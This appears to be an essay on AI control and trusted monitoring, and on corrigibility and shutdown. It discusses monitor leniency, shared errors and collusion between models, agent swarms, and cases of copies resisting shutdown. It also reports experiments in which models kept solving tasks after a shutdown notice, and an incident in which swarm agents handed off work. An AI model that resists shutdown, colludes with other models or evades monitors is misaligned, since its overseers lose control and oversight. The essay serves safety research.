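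## AI control and trusted monitoring

Debate requires a second AI that gains when the first one loses. Monitoring seems to require less, because a monitor only has to read another AI's work and report what looks wrong. As monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) explain in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monitors are now the main check on the agents that developers use internally, and developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.

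*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes offline monitors, which read transcripts of finished work. They can therefore reveal a harmful action but can't block it.

Suppose a company promises that if one of its agents tampers with a safety test, a person will know within a day, and no other agent will go on tampering for the same reason. The argument for this promise has three premises:

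- Separation: whatever makes the watched AI misbehave doesn't also keep the monitor from reporting it. The two must not share a reward or a conversation, and if the misbehaviour could come from the weights, they must not have identical parameters.
- Sampling: one run is evidence about the others. This needs identical parameters and similar contexts.
- Reach: the response to a failure gets to everything that shares its cause. The relation it needs depends on the cause, and could be identical parameters, shared memory or shared context.

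Sampling and reach require the watched runs to be similar to one another, and separation requires the monitor to differ from the AI it watches. A developer can have both unless the monitor is another run of the same AI. If the two share weights, any suspicion that training gave the watched AI bad aims applies to the monitor too.

### How separate a monitor has to be

A monitor can fail even when it has no bad aim or reason to keep quiet. In one test by Khullar and colleagues, a model rated its own working and broken software patches. When it saw the patches in a fresh context, a randomly chosen working patch outscored a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch later in the conversation that had produced it, and to 89% when it wrote the patch and the rating in a single response. In another test, monitors in the original conversation were five times as likely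 to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the code.

Khullar and colleagues doubt that this leniency has the same cause as deliberate collusion, but both lead to better ratings for dangerous actions. The effect is much weaker when a model rates output it didn't produce, so a developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples from other sources can overestimate how well it will rate its own output.

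Giving the monitor a fresh context is easy, so there is little reason not to. Different weights are harder to arrange and don't guarantee that the monitor is impartial. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

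To measure how alike two models' mistakes are, Goel and colleagues start from an older formula that corrects for agreement by chance. If c is how often the models are both right or both wrong, and e is how often this would happen if their errors were unrelated, then

k = (c − e) / (1 − e)

Two reviewers who are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of cases by chance. If they actually match on 91%, k is 0.5. With that nine-point increase in agreement, both are wrong on 5.5% of cases instead of 1%. Goel and colleagues refined the formula to count different wrong answers as disagreement, and confirmed that more capable models share more mistakes.

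Some measures make models look more alike than they are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome moves all three errors in the same direction. Three forecasters who each correctly gave a 70% chance to an event that didn't happen would have identical errors.

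The promise holds if the monitor flags enough of the harmful actions that the watched model would really take. As with the auditors Ruth and Omar, this doesn't require complete independence. OpenAI and Anthropic estimate how often their monitors flag such actions by using synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain them. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the transcripts get past later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

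### What "trusted" describes

The word could apply to several things, and each kind of trust rests on different evidence.

| What the developer trusts | Possible evidence | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Good behaviour in many varied tests | Further training |
| An instance | A fresh context with narrow instructions | Something it reads while working |
| A persona | Character training and consistent conduct | A change of character |
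| A limit on ability | Failure at tasks that a plot would require | Training, tools or helpers that add ability |

An early essay on AI control, *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, relies on the last of these. It recommends training a model on quiz questions about how a deceptive AI should plan and about the model's own situation. A model that still does badly is very unlikely to be deceiving anyone, which is the reasoning behind using weak models to watch strong ones. The essay tentatively predicts that GPT-4 would do fairly poorly.

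A commenter asked whether "trusted" just means aligned, and the author answered that it mostly means "we are sure that it isn't egregiously unaligned". The word therefore describes the developers' evidence about a model more than the model's character. A strong model could have excellent aims and still be untrusted because nobody can rule out that it is pretending.

The advantage of a limit on ability over the other three is that it applies to every instance and persona, because no persona can do what the weights can't support. But it limits a single model working alone, and communicating agents can together solve problems that none of them could solve individually. The essay also assumed that a model would have to think through a deception in a single forward pass. One commenter objected that models trained by reinforcement learning could spread their planning over many passes, and the author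 agreed that the argument fails if models get a way to reason that people can't read.

Practice has moved away from weak monitors. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical. Frontier models are among the most capable, so their developers can't call them trusted on the ground that they are too weak to plot. They have to rely on the model's weights, persona or context, where the evidence is less conclusive. monika_j and Hobbhahn are right to separate the claim that "the monitors are trusted" from the claim that they would detect misbehaviour, because making a monitor more capable helps with detection but makes trust harder to justify.

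### A monitor from the same base

The hardest case is a monitor fine-tuned from the same base model as the AI it watches. The two share pretraining but not parameters, so the developer can truthfully call them different models. The monitor may be free of flaws that arose in the watched model's later training, but both models probably inherited any flaw the base model already had.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the base has a serious flaw, and a 3% chance that each model acquires one in its own later training. Then:

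Chance that the watched model is flawed: 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 4.9%

Chance that both are flawed: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03² ≈ 2.1%

On its own, the monitor is also about 95% likely to be sound. But the company needs it only when the watched model is flawed, and in those cases the monitor has about a 42% chance of being flawed too. If the monitor had the same overall risk but an unrelated base model, that chance would be only 4.9%. Models from different companies would probably fall between these two figures, since they learn from much of the same text.

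The shared base may also help the monitor understand the other model's work, and the monitor is likely to be capable enough to notice subtle faults. But sharing a base might make it easier for two flawed models to coordinate, and experiments on subliminal learning give the developer a reason not to train the monitor on the watched model's outputs.

If the developer then discovers a flaw in the watched model, the reach premise requires suspending the monitor until someone has checked it for the same flaw. The investigators would lose their best tool for reading transcripts when they have the most to read. Wijk and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they analysed the July incident with a model that had taken part in it. They noticed no case of it lying to them but couldn't rule that out. A developer can prepare by keeping a second monitor built on a different base model, even if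 it is less capable. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) leaves open whether a model can fairly audit another from the same company.

### A thousand runs

The sampling premise can fail even when no one intends harm. Suppose a company uses 1,000 model runs a day to answer customers' letters, and each run has a 1% chance of including another customer's address, for an average of ten failures a day. A person reads 100 of the replies, chosen at random.

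If the failures are independent, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Now suppose that all the runs load the same notes each morning, and that on one day in a hundred the notes contain an error that makes every run fail. The expected number of failures is still ten a day, because 1% of 1,000 is ten. But they all happen on that one day, when 1,000 customers get someone else's address, so the sample shows a failure on only 1% of days.

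Reading more letters wouldn't raise that 1%, because one letter is enough to reveal the problem on the bad day. But the company could draw the wrong conclusion from a good day. If failures were independent, 100 clean letters would make a failure rate above 3% unlikely. If failures share a cause, the 100 letters count as one observation, and the company would get the same clean result half the time even if the notes were wrong on half of all days.

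Most real cases fall between full independence and full dependence. If the company splits its runs into ten groups of 100, each with its own notes, a sample spread over all ten shows a failure on about 10% of days, while a sample from one group shows one on only 1%. Sampling more groups is therefore more informative than reading more letters from the same group. GovAI asks companies to report the fraction of outputs that they monitor, which would be useful, but 10% coverage in this example could provide anywhere from one to 100 independent observations.

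The monitor's misses can coincide too. Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had labelled. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught about 80% of sandbagging (hiding an ability). If an auditor did equally well on 1,000 runs with ten failures, it would catch about eight and raise about 50 false alarms. If all 1,000 runs failed in the same way and produced similar transcripts, it might catch all of them or none. In the worst case, where its misses all coincide, it would have a 20% chance of missing every failure, compared with practically zero if its misses were independent.

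Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but don't look feasible where it is vital to catch nearly every case. Even an estimate needs a lot of data. If a company expects 50 false alarms a day, it can subtract them from the total, but the actual number would vary by about seven from day to day, which is almost as large as the eight real cases it is trying to count. Over 100,000 runs the same calculation would be fairly precise, provided the failures didn't all have the same cause.

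### How shared weights help overseers

Shared causes also make an overseer's job easier. On the day with the bad notes, one wrongly addressed letter is evidence about all 1,000 runs, and correcting one file fixes them all. If ten runs fail independently, stopping one does nothing about the other nine, and the overseer would have to read all 1,000 letters to find them. Human staff partly share this drawback, because retraining one careless clerk doesn't make the others more careful.

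The same advantage applies to flaws from training, because the copies have identical weights. If testers find that a model invents legal citations, they have good reason to expect the same from every copy in similar contexts, and one round of retraining can produce a corrected version to replace them all. A company can benefit most by starting one run and checking its work before starting the other 999. This works well against problems whose cause is present in every run from the start, but it won't reveal problems caused by something only later runs encounter.

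Retraining a model does not fix runs that continue on the old weights, copies on a customer's own servers, or versions that someone had already fine-tuned. If the cause is in a shared folder, retraining may leave it there for the next run to read. If the cause is a misleading web page, other models that open the page may fail as well. Responders can easily stop whatever their controls let them stop, such as a session or an account, without checking whether the cause is confined to that session or account.

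### Watching a swarm

Suppose forty runs of an AI agent in an office each detect the same broken printer and order a replacement. Each order is sensible, within budget and properly recorded, so a monitor that reads the transcripts one at a time has nothing to flag. The company receives forty printers even though it monitored every run.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formalizes this point. A harm can follow from the combined records of several agents without following from any one agent's records. A company that controls all the agents can merge their records chronologically and review them as one long run. If other companies control some of the agents, it has only the messages that passed between the companies.

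A reviewer who reads runs separately can also blame the wrong part of a system. In an example from *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), an agent keeps giving a tool bad inputs, and the failures look like a fault in the tool. When one agent retries what another got wrong, a monitor may have no record of whether the retry worked.

Single-run review remains better for many failures. It takes little compute, many monitors can do it in parallel, and if one agent deletes the wrong files, a reviewer can find out why from that agent's transcript. The work of group review grows quickly with the number of runs, since comparing every pair among 1,000 runs takes 499,500 comparisons. Group review also gives the reviewer too much to read. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis for the July investigation, says a single analysis agent could read only a tiny fraction of the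 data. The investigators learned about the main coordinator only on their third visit, after they obtained a much more complete set of transcripts. They worked out what had happened largely by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

That suggests a way to combine the two kinds of review with less work. A monitor can first check what passes between runs, such as messages, shared files and orders to the same supplier, and then read the individual transcripts that this check flags. In the office, a list of the day's purchases would have been enough. Researchers at Oxford are working on a method that could help when the messages look innocent. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* describes it as a technique that uses agents' internal activity to detect whether they are secretly working together.

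A monitor that reviews a large group of agents can itself become a swarm. The July investigators' analysis agents often managed nested trees of subagents, so details could get lost or distorted at every level before reaching a person. Wijk and colleagues also worried that reading about collusion could make it more salient to their own agents. A group monitor has to read the watched agents' shared memory, but it doesn't need write access and shouldn't share their reward.

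A swarm also weakens the sampling and reach premises, because its members can persuade one another and a member's messages remain after it is stopped. Greenblatt's main conclusion was that there are no good approaches yet for understanding or overseeing what AI swarms do and aim for.

### Forks and recurring personas

The sampling premise is strongest just after a running process forks, because the branches have the same weights and nearly the same context. It weakens as their contexts diverge, and after separate fine-tuning, test results from one branch apply only partly to the other. The reach premise weakens sooner, since correcting one branch's context doesn't change the other's. An overseer needs a register of branches that also includes any monitors from the same base. If one branch reviews the other's work, the reviewer is still in the conversation that produced it, and Khullar and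 colleagues found monitors too lenient in that arrangement.

Two models with the same persona may treat the same misbehavior as acceptable, which makes one a less independent check on the other. But the shared persona brings few of the benefits of using a single model, because the weights differ. A test that finds no problems in one model is poor evidence about the other, and retraining one doesn't change the other.

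Hall and Thompson found a similar problem by accident. When they tried to use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as auditors, both models refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that rewording the prompt would have prevented the refusals, which may reflect a shared character or just similar training. Still, a company that kept one of these models as a backup for the other would have had no monitor for these transcripts. It could check for this in advance by testing both models on the same planted failures and counting each refusal as a miss.

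## Shutdown and corrigibility

When a monitor raises a justified alarm, someone has to stop the AI. Most research on shutdown is about whether the AI would allow this. When many instances of one model are at work, people also have to decide what to stop, and the log entry "AI stopped" could refer to at least four different actions.

| Action | What ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a run | One instance | Other instances, including any that the stopped one launched |
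| Stopping all instances | Everything now running on the weights | The weights, saved conversations and shared notes, from which work can resume |
| Withdrawing the weights | New runs on the developer's machines | Copies elsewhere, fine-tuned versions, and jobs that pass to another model |
| Retiring a persona | One character in one product | The same weights under another character, and the same character in other models |

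A later row doesn't always include the earlier ones. Removing a weights file from storage doesn't end runs on machines that have already loaded it. If a developer withdraws a model while agents are using it, a fallback list can move their jobs to another model. A company can retire a persona by rewriting a system prompt, without stopping anything.

Withdrawal is often reversible. OpenAI quarantined the weights of its internal model after the July incident, and Anthropic committed in 2025 to preserving the weights of models it retires. Users lose access to a retired Claude model, but Anthropic could run it again. A model with long-term goals would have less to lose from withdrawal than from deletion, but the company has to keep the stored weights secure.

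### Four conditions and a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, require a corrigible agent to meet at least four conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
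- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

The last condition means that a corrigible agent may create other agents only if they are corrigible too.

An agent can usually achieve more of its goal by continuing to run, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. A developer could try to offset this by rewarding the agent for shutting down, but a fixed reward is hard to set. If the reward is worth less than the agent expects from continuing to run, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button. If it is worth more, the agent has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

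Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong introduced, adjusts the reward automatically. Let N be the value of the agent's normal goal, and S the value it gets from an orderly shutdown. If someone presses the button, the agent receives S plus a correction f that depends on its earlier action a:

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from its normal work and 2 from shutting down. The correction adds 8 to the utility of shutting down, so the agent expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore won't give up any of its normal goal to change the chance of a press.

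The correction fails when the agent creates subagents. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is writing software to control the heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines obey the shutdown signal would slow the work slightly:

| Design | Normal value | Shutdown value | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the signal | 9.9 | 2 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
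| Machines ignore the signal | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent chooses machines that ignore the shutdown signal, because the correction compensates it for anything that goes wrong after the shutdown button is pressed. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds no matter how little the agent saves by choosing them or how badly the shutdown goes. The agent itself would stop when told to, but its machines would keep digging.

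Because an agent of this kind plans as if nobody will press the shutdown button, it also has a reason to cause its own shutdown whenever it gets bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, it expects 10, because the button then goes unpressed only on heads.

Telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else wouldn't work either. Soares and colleagues point out that it might then spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

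### Subagents and successors

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) models an AI's decision to obey and its shutdown as separate variables. In this model, shutdown is complete only when the AI and any subagents have stopped. An AI that had earlier created unstoppable subagents could decide to obey and still fail to shut down. By this standard, the engineer's log entry is false if the stopped run had launched a subagent that was still working.

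They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three requirements:

- Obedience: whenever the human requests shutdown, the AI and its subagents stop.
- Vigilance: the AI ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information the human has, continuing would be worse than stopping.
- Caution: shutting the AI down would not, on average, leave the human below an agreed neutral level.

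Carey and Everitt prove that, on average, such an agent doesn't leave the human worse off than that neutral level. Without the caution requirement, an AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Their model contains only one agent, though. Shutdown covers subagents because the AI created them, but the engineer's several hundred other runs aren't subagents of the one that stopped. If the engineer wants those runs to stop too, the definition of shutdown has to include them, and the request has to be able to reach each one.

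Taylor's variation, causal indifference, deals with the building site better. The agent considers two worlds, one where someone outside its control has set the request to "continue" and one where they have set it to "stop". It adds its normal value in the first to its shutdown value in the second. With the figures above, obedient machines score 9.9 + 2 = 11.9 and disobedient ones score 10 − 1,000 = −990, so the agent builds obedient machines. Because it treats the request as fixed, the agent has no reason to influence the request. But Carey and Everitt point out that it also has no reason to keep people properly informed, so they may not know when to ask it to stop.

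In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated an agent that ran a car factory. People could press a button to end the production of petrol cars, which earned the agent a reward before the press and a penalty afterwards. Without a correction, the agent lobbied to delay the press. A version of indifference ended the lobbying but left the agent with no preference about whether the subagent it built for a second assembly line obeyed a stop signal. Holtman added a penalty for situations in which the agent could no longer perform adequately after a press, and the agent then built only subagents that obeyed the signal.

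This solution depended on what the shutdown reward measured. If the subagent made petrol engines instead of whole cars, none of the simulated agents had a reason to make it stoppable, because the reward function counted only finished cars. Holtman considers adding a penalty for unstoppable subagents but finds both "subagent" and "stopped" hard to define. For example, an agent might subsidise a hobby club whose members build engines for its cars. After the stop button is pressed, the agent would probably end the subsidy, but it isn't clear whether it should also disband the club or prevent the members from starting another with their own money.

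Holtman's proof of corrigibility assumes that the agent will usually prefer subagents it can stop, because it may need to give them different work later. That is plausible for a single agent whose plans change, but less plausible for a long job with a fixed goal, where a subagent that can't be stopped might be the most reliable.

An agent that modifies itself raises the same problem, because its later version is a successor that may have different goals. Holtman thinks Soares and colleagues were too pessimistic about this, partly because their model places the agent's reward function outside the world, where nothing can change it. An agent whose reward function can change has a reason to protect it, including the part that governs shutdown, but a large enough offer can outweigh that reason. In one simulation, a visitor offered the agent extra petrol cars if it removed its own correction.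 The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and its successor went back to lobbying. With a large penalty for changing the reward function, the agent did not accept until the offer reached just over 5,000 cars.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) instead lets the agent reject any change to its goals without penalty. The agent's reward for an action is the value that action would have if the agent rejected the change, plus a small bonus if it doesn't reject it. Because it can reject changes without penalty, the agent has no reason to interfere with the people making them, and the bonus leads it to accept the changes.

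To extend this to subagents, Hudson requires a subagent and all its predecessors to agree before anyone can update it, and gives each the same bonus for accepting. The reward function also penalises actions that create agents without this arrangement. The proof assumes the developer already knows which actions those are, but Hudson acknowledges that identifying them in practice requires a better understanding of agent boundaries. An agent might produce much the same effect as an unstoppable subagent by scheduling a nightly program, or by signing a contract that a supplier has to fulfil whatever happens to the agent.

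### Thornley's theorem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This aim is narrower than corrigibility, which also covers repairing the button and creating corrigible subagents. Thornley proves three theorems about why even this is hard to achieve.

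In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press would be 50%, 10% or 90% respectively. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down at once, and otherwise it keeps running. Its choice affects only the chance of a press, so trying to influence the button doesn't use up resources it could spend on its goal. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

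- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- It judges an action by predicting what it will choose or get at the next step.
- It doesn't care, in itself, whether it tried to influence the button.
- It is indifferent to shifts of probability between prospects that it likes equally.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
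- It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting the first instead of the second.

An agent that prefers to keep running will therefore reliably try to prevent a press, while an agent that prefers shutdown will reliably try to cause one. In the example, trying to prevent a press raises the agent's chance of continuing from 50% to 90%, and under the six assumptions it has no reason to accept the lower chance.

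This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about whether the button is pressed, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that such agents would rarely be useful. The theorem assumes that, given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or likes both exactly equally. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either a short or a long run, and prefers more facts within runs of the same length. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, it can lack a preference in at most six. The third theorem shows that more patient agents will give up more at an early stage to influence the button later.

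The first theorem allows for other agents with the same goal. But it assumes that the agent prefers one outcome to the other, and the strength of that preference depends on what happens after the shutdown button is pressed. If other copies carry on the same work, shutdown may set back the agent's goal very little.

### One copy among a hundred

Suppose a hundred copies contribute equally to a goal worth 100, so stopping one costs the goal 1. Suppose also that resistance succeeds half the time and costs 2 units of whatever the copy values. If successful resistance would save an amount L, a copy has a reason to resist when

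0.5 × L > 2, which means L > 4

A single agent that did all the work would have a hundred times as much to lose from shutdown as one of a hundred copies sharing that work, so it would resist where the copy wouldn't. But stopping one copy also achieves less for its overseers, because if the goal is harmful, the other copies still do 99% of the harm. If they take over the stopped copy's share, stopping it changes nothing, and the copy had no reason to resist.

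| What each copy values | Whom the overseers stop | What one copy could save | Reason to resist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The common goal | One copy | 1 | No |
| The common goal | All, and a copy can protect only its own run | 1 | No |
| The common goal | All, and a copy can block the order or restart the others | 100 | Yes |
| Only its own run, worth 100 to it | One copy | 100 | Yes |
| Only its own run, worth 100 to it | All | 100 | Yes, each for itself |

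If the overseers order all hundred copies to stop, a copy that can protect only itself still saves just 1. A copy that can block the order for everyone, or survive and relaunch the other ninety-nine, saves 100, so more than one copy might try. If their attempts succeed or fail independently, the fifth adds 1/32 to the chance of success, which is worth about 3.1. A sixth would be worth only 1.6, less than the 2 given up by trying. If the copies coordinate well, five would therefore try, and the chance that all five fail is about 3%.

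A copy that values only its own run would resist being stopped, even if it were the only one the overseers tried to stop, but it would have no reason to help other copies resist. If the overseers tried to stop all hundred copies and each resisted separately, about fifty would survive on average.

A developer who tests shutdown only by stopping single copies could therefore get a reassuring result that doesn't hold for an order to stop every copy. The developer should also test that order in a setting where one copy appears able to save the others.

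### Whose trajectory counts

Thornley's proposed solution, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), drops the assumption that the agent can compare any two prospects. The proposal is to train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition called POST. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent that cares about paperclips would prefer 20 paperclips to 10 if both trajectories lasted 40 steps, but would have no preference between 20 in 40 steps and 10 in 50.

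Lacking a preference here means choosing at random, which isn't the same as liking two options equally. In Thornley's example, someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. A POST-agent's lack of preference is more extreme, because no improvement to a trajectory of one length can make the agent prefer it to one of a different length.

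With some further conditions, POST leads the agent to ignore any effect its actions have on how long it will run. Roughly, it scores an action a by

Σ w(l) × E[value | length l, a], summed over the possible lengths l

The weights w(l) stay the same whatever the agent does, so the agent behaves much as a person might if they were certain that nothing could change their chance of dying at each moment. Thornley's main argument for POST is that it is simple, because a developer doesn't need to teach the agent everything that people would count as resisting shutdown.

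Some critics doubt that the agent would stay this way. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make contracts or commitments that complete them. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies with a formal argument, denying that such preferences lead agents to choose strategies that are worse in every case. Thornley himself answers that an agent can avoid bad sequences of trades by making a plan and sticking to it, so it doesn't need to change its preferences. This shows that POST can last, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does in a trained model.

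Copies raise a different problem, because it is no longer clear whose trajectory to measure. Suppose an instance expects its overseers to stop it after step 40. By then it can either make 10 paperclips or make nine and launch a copy that will make 50 afterwards.

If a trajectory's length is the lifespan of one instance, both trajectories last 40 steps, so POST allows the instance to prefer 59 paperclips to 10. The instance would give something up to leave a copy behind, though not to avoid its own shutdown.

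A developer could instead measure a trajectory's length until the last instance of the model stops. Launching the copy would then lengthen the trajectory, so the instance would have no preference for launching it. But suppose a hundred instances are running and the overseers want to stop one. The last instance stops at the same time whether or not they succeed, so the two trajectories have the same length and POST would allow the agent to resist.

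To cover both cases, the developer could record the stopping time of every instance and train the agent to have no preference between trajectories whose records differ. This would require a complete list of instances, which is possible only if someone can count them. It would also make the agent less useful, because a lead agent wouldn't make any effort to restart a crashed subagent.

An exact copy of a POST-agent has the same weights, so it would probably accept its own shutdown if the overseers could find it. The same isn't true of a subagent that runs on a different model.

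### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that existing arguments don't show it is hard to build a competent agent that would shut down when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad separately argues that some proposed solutions reduce performance too much.

Thorstad's main objection to Thornley's first theorem is that it leaves out the request to shut down. An AI might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, just as a dog that prefers to eat something disgusting may still drop it when asked. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Such an agent might come to prefer shutdown, or might care whether it had tried to influence the shutdown button, which contradicts one of the six assumptions.

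Thornley had already answered part of this in 2024. A developer can train an agent not to interfere with a shutdown button, but the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference it encountered in training. Even a general aversion to interference might be too weak when the agent has an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal. Nobody understands AI systems well enough to rule out either possibility. Thorstad replies that an agent that doesn't always do what people want can still heed an urgent warning about a catastrophe.

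Both points seem right because they address different questions. Thorstad is assessing whether the theorem makes catastrophe likely, which it doesn't without further assumptions about the AI's preferences. A developer who promises that an AI will stop needs positive evidence that it will, not just a plausible story about an obedient agent. With many instances, a request also affects only those that receive it. If the engineer's message enters one run's context, the other runs have no new information and keep their existing preferences.

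Thorstad raises a similar objection to the claim that most goals favour self-preservation. An agent may have many goals, including respect for human wishes, and an existential catastrophe would damage many of them. Thorstad also rejects a formal result by Krakovna and Kramar, which assumes that every reward function consistent with an agent's training is equally likely. Current models generalise better than this assumption implies, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino garden snake just because it never saw one in training.

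One objection to POST is that it can make an agent less useful. In a grid game described by Thorstad, an agent has two steps to collect coins but can press a button to extend the game to five steps. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects both coins. A POST-agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, and would still do so if the long game offered a thousand times as many coins. Thornley and the other researchers who trained such agents accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one.

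A defender of POST could answer that people should decide how long an AI runs, and that they can extend a run when it is going well. This answer works well for a coding job with a clear deadline, but less well for an agent that has to keep equipment working while nobody is watching. Hudson also worries that an agent that ignores how its actions affect its lifespan may give too much weight to very unlikely situations, which could make it perform badly or even resist correction.

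### What shutdown experiments have measured

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

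According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers added that the instruction applied even if complying interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

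Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, suspected that unclear instructions explained the behaviour. When they told three leading models that complying meant continuing to request the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the models were to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted after that explanation, so this is fairly strong evidence that the models were trying to finish their task.

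Thorstad adds that none of the tasks involved serious harm, and that most of the trouble under clear instructions came from one model. These are good reasons not to infer a general drive for self-preservation. But unclear instructions are still a practical problem, because someone stopping an AI in an emergency may write a hurried message. OpenAI has also since released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and we can infer little from the results for o3 and GPT-5 about how these newer models would respond.

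The script applied only to the run that was solving the problems, so the experiment didn't measure whether an instance would protect other instances or another model. A follow-up could use four versions of the notice: the script will end this run, stop every run of the model, delete its weights, or end another model's run. If resistance rose sharply between the first two versions, that would suggest the model acts to preserve something its copies share. Researchers would have to word all four equally clearly, because small differences in wording had large effects in the original test.

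### Shutdown with a swarm, a fork and a recurring persona

The promise for the audit could be that a harmful activity stops when an authorised person orders it to, and that nothing the AI has set up restarts it. The argument for this depends on the order reaching every process that can continue the activity. Such a process might have the same weights as the stopped run, or share only a folder of notes with it.

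Ending one run in a swarm may not end its work, because the agent may already have handed its project to another agent, as the first coordinator did in the July incident. Activity fell sharply when many of the July runs ended at once, which supports stopping the members together, though the remaining agents may also have stopped because they were getting no results.

The order in which overseers act can also matter. Suppose each of a swarm's 1,000 members has a 5% chance per minute of launching another. The swarm gains about 50 members a minute, so overseers who stop 50 a minute make no progress. If they first remove the members' permission to launch new ones, they can stop all 1,000 in 20 minutes at the same rate. They should also freeze the shared task list so that a resumed session can't pick up the unfinished jobs.

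In Claude Code, a teammate can reject a shutdown request from the lead agent. This is useful when the lead has misjudged how much work remains, but in an emergency the user needs a control that works without the teammate's agreement.

After a running process forks, a stop order added to one branch's context doesn't reach the other. A branch restarted from an earlier snapshot may also lack the order. The overseer should therefore keep stop orders outside the branches, in a register that the software checks before starting or resuming any branch.

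Soares and colleagues require a corrigible agent to preserve its shutdown behavior when it modifies itself, but in fine-tuning the developer modifies the model. Even if the original model is fully corrigible, a fine-tuned version may not be. The developer therefore has to test how each version responds to shutdown, including versions made for harmless purposes such as customer service.

A recurring persona can survive all four kinds of shutdown if it also appears in models the overseer doesn't control. Retiring a character from one company's product won't remove it from a rival's model or from a prompt users have saved. If the persona's goal were to survive somewhere, it would have little reason to resist the end of one run, just as a single copy among the hundred would have little reason to resist. Its acceptance of that shutdown would then be poor evidence of how it would respond if someone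 tried to remove it everywhere.

The same character might also accept shutdown in one model and resist it in another, because their training may differ. A developer can honestly promise to stop the persona only in the models and products it controls, and only after testing how each responds to a shutdown order.
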